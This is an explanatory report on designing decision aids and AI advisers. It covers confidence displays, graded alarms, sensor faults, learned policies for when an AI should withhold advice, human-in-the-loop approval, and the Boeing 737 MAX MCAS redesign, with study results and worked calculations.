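### An icing aid that displayed its confidence

Besides labeling the quality of a reading, an aid can display a confidence level for its own advice. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots. Their experiment followed a 2001 experiment that compared status and command displays. The aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice, and each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator.

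Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence. According to slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, the display showed the current confidence and how it had changed over time.

The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. This matters with icing because a pilot who has started the wrong recovery may still have time to change. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Since the other pilots already knew the aid's overall reliability, the benefit seems to have come from knowing when to doubt the aid.

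This is the best evidence for showing doubt to professionals who must act quickly. But the display can help only if the confidence it shows falls on the approaches where the aid is wrong. If it stayed high, pilots would have a reason to persist with a bad response.

Designers must also decide how often to show such cues. NDIA describes a 2020 study by Okamura and Yamada in which people judged an aid's trustworthiness better with any kind of cue than with none. The resulting advice was to show cues only when people clearly trust the aid too much or too little. To follow this advice, a designer needs a way to measure the operator's trust during the work.

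### Alarms with more than two levels

A likelihood alarm has graded levels instead of just on and off. The pump aid, for example, could show an amber warning when the vibration might mean a worn bearing and a red alarm when it almost certainly does. The levels show how likely the fault is, not how serious it would be.

One argument for grading is that people may forgive a false warning more easily than a false alarm. A warning indicates only that something might be wrong, so people need not count it as an error if nothing is wrong.

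Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared on-off and graded alarm systems while participants also did another task. With the on-off system, 43 percent of alarms were true, and participants responded to about 70 percent of them. The graded system split the same alerts into alarms, which were true 88 percent of the time, and warnings, which were true 29 percent of the time. Participants responded to 99 percent of the alarms and 31 percent of the warnings. They trusted the graded system more and did better on both tasks with it.

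Some participants could check the alerts against raw data. This improved their decisions with both systems, but worsened their performance on the other task when they had on-off alarms. Graded alarms avoided this problem, probably because participants could tell from the levels which alerts were worth checking. Graded alarms with access to raw data gave the best results, which supports NRC's advice to provide both labels and individual readings.

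A related experiment shows more clearly where the benefit comes from. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) had 44 master's students run a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system inspected 100 containers, about 30 of them faulty. They had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container and could not check it themselves. All three versions of the system gave 68 alerts and had the same sensitivity (a d′ of 1.7). The number of levels includes the green light for a good container.

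| System | Alert | Number given | Share that were true | Number acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three levels | Yellow warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four levels | Amber warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four levels | Yellow warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with four levels and the most with two. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly.

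We can estimate both errors from the table because the students could not tell true alerts from false ones within a level. With two levels, they would have made about 22 unnecessary repairs and ignored about 13 true alerts. With three levels, they would have made about 10 unnecessary repairs and ignored about 12 true alerts, and with four, about 9 of each. Adding levels therefore prevented many unnecessary repairs but did much less to help the students catch faults, which usually matters more in a plant.

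The students also had little reason to worry more about missing a fault than about making an unnecessary repair, because each lost them two points. If a miss were ten times as bad, it would be worth acting on any alert with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being true. The yellow warnings in the four-level system met that standard, but the students ignored 33 of the 34. A designer who adds a low level to an alarm system should expect busy operators to ignore it.

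Wiczorek and colleagues raise the possibility that the students reduced the four levels to two by acting on red and amber and ignoring yellow. If so, an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well. The graded system would still have one advantage, since the yellow warnings would remain on the screen for an operator with time to look into them.

*Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) compared two-state and three-state alarms in a study of 60 students. The students controlled a simulated water system while monitoring a separate panel for two faults, a broken steam line and a ruptured tube in a steam generator. When they acknowledged an alert, the panel showed indicators for diagnosing the fault. Alerts from the two-state alarm were true half the time. The three-state alarm split its alerts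 into alarms, which were true 90 percent of the time, and warnings, which were true 10 percent of the time.

Ragsdale and colleagues scored the students on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The students scored 0.92 with the three-state alarm and 0.47 with the two-state alarm at choosing which steam-line alerts to respond to. The design of the experiment explains much of this gap. The two-state alarm gave no clue about which of its alerts were true, and the score counted looking into a false alert as a mistake, although a careful operator would have looked. The diagnosis scores are more informative, and they improved less with the three-state alarm, from 0.92 to 0.97 for the steam line and from 0.66 to 0.76 for the ruptured tube.

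The three-state alarm also had a drawback. When it gave only a warning, students tended not to look at the indicators for the steam line, and not knowing the line's condition made it harder for some of them to judge the alerts for the tube. Ragsdale and colleagues acknowledge that professional operators may decide differently from students and that the simulator was simple.

### Ratings that people ignore

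Other experiments found no benefit from showing more detail. Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots did no better with three levels of traffic alert than with two. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) found no advantage for graded alarms when checking an alert took more effort.

The most consistent negative results come from the dot-judging task, in which Bartlett and McCarley found that people seemed to ignore the aid's ratings of its own evidence. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis covering the same experiments, adds that people performed about as well with plain answers as with graded ones.

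People might have ignored the ratings because they were hard to read. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, therefore varied how the aid presented its judgments to see whether people would combine them better with their own. The format made no difference.

*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that people working with an aid that gave an answer and an estimate of its certainty were much less efficient than pairs of people working together. So the difficulty of combining two uncertain opinions probably doesn't fully explain why people use such aids inefficiently.

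These results may not carry over to an aid in poor condition. The dot-task aid was wrong only 7 percent of the time, so a low rating would seldom have justified overruling it. Its users' main mistake was giving it too little weight. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had to recover from their aid's errors, and they could see and feel how the aircraft responded.

Evidence from AI advisers is somewhat more favourable. Cues about the likely accuracy of ChatGPT's advice helped physicians use it, and in the experiment with five AIs, people did better when an AI's confidence matched its performance. Neither result shows what happens when an AI's inputs deteriorate during use. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people have to readjust their trust when an AI's performance fluctuates or conflicts with other sources.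 A confidence display can help them do that only if the fault that makes the advice worse also lowers the displayed confidence.

### Confidence from the same bad readings

Often the fault will not lower the confidence, because the aid calculates both from the same data. The pump aid shows how this happens. Let x be the vibration reading, in standard deviations above the average for a sound bearing. If the two bell curves are equally wide, Bayes' theorem gives

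odds of a worn bearing = prior odds × exp(d′x − d′²/2)

Take the quiet sensor, with a d′ of 3.97, and a pump that has just run dry, so that the chance of a damaged bearing is 1 in 10 before anyone looks at the vibration. The true vibration is two standard deviations above average, and the sensor drifts upward:

| Drift in the sensor | Reading (x) | Chance of a worn bearing that the aid displays |
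|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 11% |
| One standard deviation | 3 | 86% |
| Two standard deviations | 4 | 99.7% |

The aid now shows wear as almost certain, although the bearing has not changed. Drift in the other direction can hide a worn bearing just as convincingly, and a sensor stuck at its normal value would keep the displayed chance of wear near zero whatever happened to the pump.

In this situation, showing confidence can be worse than showing a plain alert, because in a graded system the drift turns a doubtful reading into a red alarm. Participants in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment responded to about 70 percent of ordinary alarms but 99 percent of those at the top level. They were right to trust the top-level alarms, which had proved reliable, but with a faulty sensor the same trust would lead operators to respond to false alarms.

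Labeling advice as valid or doubtful has the same weakness as withholding it. For ten seconds on Air France 447, the flight director accepted at least one wrong airspeed, so a "valid" label based on the same checks would also have been wrong. NRC warns that a diagnostic feature may find only the kinds of failure it was designed to find.

The same "valid" label can therefore be less reliable in an accident than on an ordinary day. Suppose that on an ordinary day 1 reading in 100 is wrong, and the checks catch 90 percent of wrong readings and never reject a good one. About 1 in 1,000 of the readings marked "valid" is then wrong. In an accident, 30 in 100 readings might be wrong, and the checks might catch only 20 percent of them because the sensors have failed together. About 1 in 4 "valid" readings would then be wrong. Operators who had learned how far to trust the label on ordinary days would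 trust it far too much in the accident.

An aid can also label its data correctly and still give wrong advice, for example when a pipe has broken and the tank holds the last of the cooling water. Checks on the data do not test the rule that turns the data into advice, so a designer who marks only the inputs has not addressed conditions the aid was not built for.

### Checks that do not share the fault

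A confidence estimate is more useful when it draws on data the fault has not affected. That means using a different sensor, preferably one that works on a different physical principle and has a separate power supply, so that one event is unlikely to affect both sensors.

NRC gives an example from the reactor. The coolant carries away the reactor's heat, so the power, the coolant's flow and its temperature rise across the core must be consistent. If the flow fell by 10 percent at constant power, the temperature rise would grow by about 11 percent. So if the flow reading falls by 10 percent and the temperatures stay the same, the flow meter is probably wrong. This check works only if the computer does not calculate the power from the same flow reading.

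A check's independence matters most when conditions make sensors fail together. In the accident with 30 wrong readings in 100, if a check still caught 90 percent of them, about 1 in 25 readings marked "valid" would be wrong, instead of 1 in 4. If the only available check uses the same sensor as the reading, the designer should mark the reading "unvalidated", because the check adds almost no information.

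The alarms in the experiment by Ragsdale and colleagues had this kind of independence by design. When both faults occurred, the indicators for the ruptured tube could mislead, but the alarm levels kept the accuracy the experimenters had set. The three-state alarm helped students diagnose the ruptured tube in just these cases. It might not help in a real plant if the alarm and the indicators used the same sensors.

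Operators may be able to make an independent check when the computer cannot. Under an engineering standard that NRC cites, designers should in such cases give operators enough additional information to deduce the actual conditions. Two professional crews at the Halden Reactor Project had to do this in four simulated accidents with missing or wrong indications. They noticed most of the problems, typically after someone pointed out a suspect reading to the whole crew, who then compared it with other indicators. Sometimes they tested a reading by acting on the plant, for example by opening a valve to see whether the indication changed as it should.

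Such a test can expose a frozen or disconnected sensor that passes all the computer's checks, but it takes time. Even when the Halden crews noticed a problem, they were confused at first and took longer to manage the accident, and the faulty instruments sometimes led them to the wrong procedure. The problems they missed came up while they were busy with another part of the accident or with the details of a procedure.

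## AI advisers that choose when to stay silent

Labels and confidence displays rely on the operator to discount doubtful advice. A designer can instead train a second model, called an advising policy, to predict in each case whether the aid's advice would improve the operator's decision, and show the advice only when the model predicts an improvement. An advising policy serves the same purpose as the break-even formula, but it evaluates each case rather than the aid's average performance.

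### A policy that waits for the person's judgment

An early demonstration comes from Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. Their participants, recruited online, estimated how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial, by committing another crime or failing to appear in court. Each case went through four steps:

1. The participant read a description of the defendant and estimated the risk, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten.
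2. A risk model, trained on 47,141 earlier cases, calculated its own estimate.
3. The advising policy used the description and both estimates to predict which estimate was closer to the truth.
4. If the policy favoured the model's estimate, the participant saw it and could revise their own. Otherwise the participant's estimate stood.

Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment. They knew what each defendant had gone on to do, so they could mark the cases where the model was more accurate than the person, about a third of the total.

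In a new experiment, 1,096 participants each judged 50 defendants, for 54,800 estimates in all. One group got advice according to the learned policy. Others got no advice, advice on every case, or advice on randomly chosen cases. For another group, the experimenters used the known outcomes to show the model's estimate exactly when it was more accurate.

The main score is 1 minus the squared error. A participant who estimates a 30 percent risk for a defendant who then breaks the terms is off by 0.7 and scores 0.51. For the error rates, Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30 percent as high risk.

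| Advice shown | Timing right | Score | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | 53% | 36% | – |
| In random cases | 58.4% | 0.755 | 39% | 44% | 68% |
| In every case | 42.0% | 0.770 | 38% | 42% | 31% |
| By the learned policy | 74.1% | 0.781 | 23% | 51% | 74% |
| With perfect timing | 100% | 0.825 | 20% | 38% | 72% |

The learned policy beat constant advice but achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that perfect timing would have brought. About a third of the defendants broke their terms, so answering 30 percent every time would have scored about 0.78, the same as people with the learned policy. The error rates are better evidence that the policy helped. They imply that participants got better at telling risky defendants from the rest, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5 with constant advice and 0.7 with the policy.

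The policy was right in 74.1 percent of cases, but a policy that never showed advice would have been right in 62.5 percent, because that is how often participants' first estimates in that group were at least as accurate as the model's. Noti and Chen's figures imply that about two-thirds of the advice the policy showed was better than the participant's own estimate, and that it withheld about a third of the advice that would have been better.

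The gain in accuracy came from when the adviser stayed silent, since people who received advice in random cases did worse than people who always received it.

The policy also changed the kind of mistake people made. For every 100 defendants, it led to about ten fewer false alarms than constant advice but three more misses. If a miss were more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, constant advice would have been better. Noti and Chen had trained the policy only on which estimate was closer to the truth, so it gave no extra weight to misses. A designer using the same method in a chemical plant would have to add that weight.

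Participants adopted the model's estimate far more often when they saw it less. Within the random group, those who happened to receive less advice tended to follow a larger share of it. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. They caution that other differences between the groups may also have contributed to the gap between 31 and 74 percent.

Constant advice seems to have made people imitate the model. The model never estimated a risk of zero, and participants who always saw its estimate almost never did either. Participants without advice estimated zero in 10.5 percent of cases, and were more accurate in those cases than on average. Participants advised under the learned policy did so in 11.0 percent of cases. Selective advice may therefore help operators keep their own judgment in case the aid fails, although the experiment did not test people after taking the advice away.

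### Predicting what the person will do with the advice

Accurate advice helps only if it changes the decision, and Noti and Chen's policy does not predict whether it will. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, estimate the effect on the decision directly. They use decisions on the same cases from people who saw the advice and from other people who did not, and train a model to predict the chance of error in each condition. For each case,

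value of showing advice = chance of error without it − chance of error with it

The best policy shows advice in cases where this value is positive. If the frequency of advice is limited, the policy prioritizes the cases with the highest values.

Giacchetta and colleagues tested this on recorded judgments of whether emails were fraudulent. People were right about 79 percent of the time without advice and 76 percent with it. A policy with a 30 percent limit on advice raised accuracy to about 81 percent. With looser limits, the policy showed advice in more cases where it wrongly predicted a benefit, and accuracy fell slightly below the level without advice. A simpler rule, which showed advice in the most uncertain cases, never did better than showing none, since advice does not necessarily help in hard cases.

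Two studies with 545 participants also compared the policy with letting people request advice. People classified 80 percent of noisy images correctly when the policy determined when advice appeared, and 77 percent when they requested it themselves. For emails, the difference was not significant (82 and 83 percent). People followed 96 percent of the email advice they requested but only 85 percent of the advice that appeared automatically, which may be why the policy did no better on emails.

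Other researchers fit the policy to a single expert. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, propose recording an expert's decisions, confidence and responses to advice on practice cases. The policy then learns where this expert tends to be wrong and which advice they tend to accept. It also counts the time and effort an expert spends on advice that contradicts their own view. For a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of error are equally bad, their approach amounts to showing contradictory advice if

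a × (2q − 1) > c

Here a is the chance that the expert accepts the advice, q is the chance that it is right, and c is the loss from considering it, as a fraction of the loss from a wrong decision. Suppose q is 0.8 and c is 0.1. Accepted advice corrects a mistake 80 percent of the time and causes one 20 percent of the time, for a net gain of 0.6. If the expert accepts half of such advice, the expected gain is 0.30, which exceeds c, so the policy shows the advice. It withholds the advice if the expert accepts only a tenth, because the expected gain falls to 0.06.

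Wolczynski and colleagues tested the method on simulated experts, mostly giving the policy exact information about which advice the experts would accept. One simulated loan officer accepted advice on the cases they judged well and rejected it on those they judged badly. This officer was wrong in 22 percent of cases alone, 41 percent with constant advice, and 22 percent with the policy, which withheld its advice. Another officer accepted advice only where they needed it, and their error rate fell from 23 percent alone to 11 percent with the policy and 10 percent with constant advice. Compared with constant advice, the policy therefore helped most when the officer was worst at filtering advice.

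A later version, *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024), simulated a heart specialist who diagnosed men correctly 90 percent of the time and women 60 percent, but was 97.5 percent confident about both. The policy adapted by mostly giving accurate, high-confidence advice that this specialist was more likely to accept. It improved more diagnoses than advising on every case did, and took up less of the specialist's time.

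The same logic could be dangerous in a control room. If an operator has ignored the pump aid's alerts for months, the policy will learn that the operator rarely accepts them and may stop showing them. The operator would then get no alert when a bearing failed. An unheeded alert takes only a few seconds of attention, a tiny loss compared with a ruined pump, so a designer who uses this method has to set c very low for serious faults.

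When one decision leads to another, the best advice can also depend on how reliably the person follows it. Suppose the quickest way to prevent an overflow takes two steps, and stopping after one makes things worse. For an operator who follows only half of the aid's recommendations, a slower, one-step remedy may be better. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, calculate the best sequence of advice from the chance that a person will follow each recommendation. Their system can also give no advice, and each piece of advice carries a fixed penalty, so the system tends to withhold advice that would make little difference.

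Chen and colleagues tried this with simulated players of a video game in which a bird has to collect stars and avoid walls. A player that chased stars received almost no advice until the walls appeared, while one that concentrated on avoiding walls received most of its advice where there were stars to collect. *When not to help* (2025) models an AI that can turn its advice on or off as a person's willingness to follow it varies, but it assumes that the advice is never wrong, so it doesn't cover the degraded conditions in which a designer would most want to limit advice.

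### How people respond to an adviser that is sometimes silent

Choosing when to stay silent can improve the average quality of an AI's advice, which makes it hard to tell how people respond to the silences themselves. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of silence from that of better advice by withholding advice at random in a preregistered experiment, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They recruited 600 people online and analysed 455, after excluding those who failed checks on their attention or their understanding of the instructions.

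Each participant made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer, but they never learned whether they were right.

One group received advice on every question. The other was told that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial. On two questions chosen at random from questions three to six, this group saw only the message "No advice available." On the last two questions, participants in both groups received a recommendation for a good option that differed from their first choice. Acceptance was the share of these recommendations that participants switched to.

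| Measure | Always advised | Advised selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, people who rated themselves expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Acceptance, everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden (1 to 5), people who rated themselves expert | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden (1 to 5), everyone else | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The 115 people who rated their financial skill highest accepted more advice from the selective AI, while the other 340 tended to accept less. After adjustment, the two groups' responses differed by about 19 percentage points, a statistically significant difference, though the drop in the less confident group was not significant by itself. People's accuracy did not predict how they responded to the silences, so confidence seems to have mattered more than skill.

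Selective advice seems mainly to have prevented a decline in acceptance of the advice. Among self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 percent over the experiment in the always-advised group and rose from 61 to 67 percent in the selective group. These figures come from only 182 decisions, and the decline was not quite significant.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental burden. Confident people have to weigh each recommendation against their own view, and silence spares them that work. Less confident people lose help they wanted and still have to make the decision. However, the measured burden accounted for an increase in acceptance of only 2.3 percentage points among the self-rated experts (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2), compared with a total difference of about 15 points. People also reported their burden only at the end,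 so it is hard to tell whether a lower burden led them to accept advice or accepting advice lowered their burden.

Advice was equally accurate in both groups, so better advice cannot explain the results. But the groups differed in more than whether the AI sometimes stayed silent. The selective group read a favourable explanation of why the AI would sometimes withhold advice. The always-advised group also received two extra recommendations to switch to the other good option, even if their first choice was already good, which could have annoyed confident people in particular. Wolczynski and colleagues checked for this and found that people who had encountered more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later, although their sample of experts was small.

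The finance experiment's results fit only partly with Noti and Chen's scarcity effect. Noti and Chen's lay participants followed advice more when it was rare, but in the finance experiment only the self-rated experts did. One possible reason is that the finance AI still advised on six of eight questions, while Noti and Chen's policy advised in little more than a third of cases.

Trained operators may respond more like the self-rated experts, since professionals tend to be confident in their own field. But a 15-minute session with two silences is a weak basis for predicting how a crew would respond after years with a selective aid. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them had used novices.

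### When conditions no longer match the training cases

The people judging defendants or retirement plans had time to think and sound data to work with. None of these experiments tested how people decide when the advising policy relies on a failing sensor. There is good reason to expect problems, because a policy learns from past cases how the person and the aid compare, and a fault can reverse that comparison.

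Suppose the level sensor in the cooling-water tank has drifted and now reads too high. The operator has looked into the tank and wants to keep the drain valve closed, but the aid recommends opening it. In the training cases, such a disagreement usually meant that the operator had missed something, so the policy shows the recommendation. The fault causes more such disagreements, so the policy may show more advice as the advice gets worse.

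The table gives invented figures for 100 disagreements over a yes-or-no decision and assumes that operators accept right and wrong advice equally often. The two acceptance rates are close to those Noti and Chen found with constant advice and with their learned policy.

| Conditions | Right decisions with no advice | If operators accept 30% of advice | If operators accept 75% of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
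| Normal: aid right in 80 of 100 | 20 | 38 | 65 |
| Sensor fault: aid right in 20 of 100 | 80 | 62 | 35 |

If selective advice makes people more willing to follow an aid, they gain more in normal conditions and lose more after a fault. In the finance experiment, confident operators accepted more advice, and they are also the people a designer might be counting on to catch the aid's errors.

Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If a policy shows advice wherever it predicts any benefit, its error rate can exceed the rate without advice by at most

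√(share of cases with advice) × typical error in the predicted benefit

The typical error is the root mean square error over the cases where the policy is used. If the policy shows advice in 30 percent of cases and its predictions are typically off by 10 percentage points, people's error rate will be at most about 5.5 points higher than without advice. If a fault increases the typical error to 30 points, the limit rises to about 16. Both limits describe the worst case, but a designer who measured the policy's errors only in normal operation could not assume that the 5.5-point limit would hold during a fault.

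The policy can also fail by staying silent. If it has learned that an operator judges pump faults well, it may withhold advice about them even when that operator is exhausted. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. A policy fitted to their early-morning performance would be out of date by late morning.

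Mou and colleagues designed a system that tracks such changes. It decides some cases itself and hands others to a person, depending on which of them is more likely to be right, and it updates its estimate using the person's recent record. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, it classified images, read chest X-rays and detected hate speech better than a system that did not account for time. It hands over decisions rather than giving advice, but an advising policy could track the operator in a similar way.

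This approach is limited in an emergency because the system needs to know whether the person's recent decisions were right, and an operator may not find out until the emergency is over. However, Mou and colleagues tested it with late, wrong and missing feedback. They also assumed that only the person changes while the task stays the same, so their results cover tired operators but not failing sensors or a broken pipe.

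Wolczynski and colleagues suggest handling changes in the task by monitoring the adviser's performance and retraining the adviser when performance declines. That could work for a bank whose customers change over several years. But a drifting level sensor can cause a false alarm within twenty minutes, long before anyone could collect new cases and retrain a model.

Silence from a learned policy is also hard to interpret. The aid may be silent because the operator's judgment is good, because its own advice is poor, or because the operator would probably ignore the advice. In Noti and Chen's experiment, the aid had a better estimate than the participant in about one in five of the cases where it stayed silent. An operator who took silence for agreement would be misled in those cases, and perhaps much more often after a fault. A message such as "No advice available" shows that the screen is still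 working, but it does not explain why the advice is missing.

A policy that waits for the operator's judgment also cannot warn an operator who has not noticed a problem. It suits a diagnosis that the crew is already working on. The pump aid is mainly meant to draw attention to a bearing nobody is watching, so its designer would need an alert that does not depend on the policy.

Better training data could solve part of the problem. The method of Giacchetta and colleagues needs examples of each kind of case with and without advice. Real emergencies provide few examples, and no plant would withhold advice at random during one. A simulator can provide cases with and without advice, as in the icing experiments, but only for faults that somebody has thought to simulate. For other faults, the designer could add a fixed rule that overrides the learned policy. If the input checks fail, for example,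 the rule could switch the policy off, notify the operator and leave the labelled readings on the screen.

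## Limiting advice compared with limiting action

Designers who stop trusting an aid's sensors usually take away its power to act before limiting what it may recommend. They reason that an unreliable aid is safe enough as long as a person makes the decision. Policy on AI often relies on the same idea, known as keeping a "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to several fields, including aviation, where the person's job is to prevent unintended harm, and debates about autonomous weapons, where it is to authorise actions with serious consequences.

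There are good reasons to let a person decide. An operator who rejects even some wrong advice prevents mistakes that the aid would have made by itself. The students in Skitka's simulated flights rejected about a third of their aid's wrong instructions, and an automatic system would have carried them all out. An operator may also know things that no sensor measures, such as that a colleague has just opened a valve by hand. An operator can often wait for another reading, while an automatic controller usually acts as soon as one reading crosses a limit.

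### A threshold between advising and acting

The break-even formula compares advice with silence. A similar formula compares advice with letting the aid act. Again, r is the aid's reliability, and a and b are the operator's accuracy after right and wrong advice. An aid that acts alone is right with probability r, and an operator who receives its advice is right with probability ar + b(1 − r). Acting gives better results if

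r > b / (1 − a + b)

The operator decides correctly despite wrong advice in b(1 − r) of all cases, and wrongly despite correct advice in (1 − a)r of them. The threshold is the reliability at which the gain from the first group equals the loss from the second.

For the ship's officer in clear weather, a is 0.95, b is 0.45 and accuracy without the aid is 0.80. Acting is best if the aid is right more than 90 percent of the time, advising between 70 and 90 percent, and silence below 70 percent. At 80 percent, for example, the advised officer is right 85 percent of the time, while the aid and the officer would each be right 80 percent of the time alone. With these figures, it makes sense to follow the usual order, in which an aid that gets worse first loses control and later stops giving advice.

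The range in which advice is best can be much narrower, though:

| Situation | Alone | After right advice | After wrong advice | Silence is best below | Acting is best above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 70% | 90% |
| Clear weather, heavier reliance | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 79% | 83% |
| Fog, advice as easy to check | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 30% | 90% |
| Fog, advice harder to check | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 57% | 67% |

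An officer who relies heavily on the aid adds little to it, so advice is the best choice only between 79 and 83 percent. The range disappears if the officer accepts right and wrong advice equally often and, working alone, would be equally accurate whether the aid is right or wrong. Accuracy with advice then falls between the aid's and the officer's, so it would be better to let the more accurate of the two decide alone.

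In Skitka's experiment, the aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, so when the students decided, they got on average less than one more response right than the aid alone would have. In Bartlett and McCarley's dot-judging experiments, people who made the decision did slightly worse than the aid alone.

### Speed, reversibility, costs and responsibility

The formula assumes that decisions take no time, that all mistakes are equally bad and that nobody can undo a mistake. If any of these assumptions is false, the answer can change.

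Suppose operators undo an aid's wrong actions as often as they would have rejected the same wrong advice, and undo its right actions no more often than they would have rejected right advice. If actions can be undone with no effort or harm, the results are the same as with advice. Asking the operator first therefore helps by preventing the harm an action would do before somebody reversed it. Opening the drain valve of a cooling-water tank for a minute may do little harm. But as Mitchell and colleagues point out, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) can delete files or make private data public, which may be impossible to undo.

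If a right action prevents a loss of B and a wrong one causes a loss of C, acting is worthwhile only when the chance that the action is right exceeds C / (B + C). If a wrong action causes nine times the loss that a right one prevents, that chance must be above 90 percent. The same rule applies to alerts, but a false alert usually does much less harm than a wrong action, so weaker evidence can justify an alert.

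Asking for approval also works less well when there are many decisions. Suppose an AI agent asks its user to approve 200 steps, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong. Without a check, the chance that at least one wrong step goes ahead is about 87 percent. If the user catches 45 percent of wrong steps, that chance is still about 67 percent. The user may also catch fewer over time, because people who approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue.

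An organisation may also want a person to decide so that somebody is responsible for the result. This can be a legitimate aim even if it doesn't improve accuracy, but it is unfair to operators who have no realistic way to check the aid. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users of AI agents are in this position, because developers tell them to review outputs and prevent harm but give them almost none of the means to do so. Their paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment on how often users miss errors.

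### The automatic trim on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how dangerous it can be to let an aid act on a faulty sensor's readings and rely on the operator to undo the action. The first plane crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and the second in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people in total (KJZZ, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026).

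Both aircraft had the maneuvering characteristics augmentation system (MCAS), which operates when the pilot is flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack is unusually high. MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Raising the nose further then takes a harder pull, as US rules on aircraft handling require.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required Boeing to change a design in which a single angle-of-attack sensor that read too high could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft's computers could detect a fault in the sensor's electrical circuit, but in both accidents the circuit was intact, so the computers treated the false reading as valid and MCAS acted on it.

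The design depended on the pilots to correct this. They had a relatively short time to either use the electric trim switches with long continuous inputs, instead of several short ones, or carry out the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Using the switches reset MCAS, which allowed it to push the nose down again. The effects of the fault became harder to reverse the longer it continued. On the Ethiopian flight, the stabilizer was so far out of position and the aircraft so fast that the manual trim wheel took great force to turn.

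The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the assumptions behind this design in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* and was concerned that the accident pilots had not responded as Boeing's safety assessment assumed they would. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions but did not give them clear direction to consider how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots.

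In November 2020, the FAA required new software with three main limits on MCAS:

- It compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it shuts MCAS down for the rest of the flight and turns on warning lights.
- MCAS can act only once each time the sensors indicate a high angle of attack.
- MCAS can't move the stabilizer so far that the pilot is unable to control the aircraft's pitch with the control column alone.

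The last two limits matter if the comparison fails. If both sensors fail in the same way, for example, MCAS could still act wrongly, but only once and by an amount the pilot could counter. The FAA says its tests confirmed this. Advice is harder to limit in this way because a designer can restrict what the aid recommends, but the pilot may still respond far too strongly.

Many commenters on the FAA's proposal wanted a third sensor, or a calculated value in its place, so that MCAS could reject one bad reading and keep working. The FAA replied that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS. The benefit of keeping MCAS on during a sensor fault is therefore small, while the possible loss is enormous, so it makes sense to switch it off when there is any serious doubt. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a system the aircraft needs to stay in the air.

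### The false alerts on the same aircraft

The false angle-of-attack reading could also set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, and disturb the pilots' airspeed and altitude displays. The software required in 2020 stopped MCAS from acting on the reading but left most of these effects in place.

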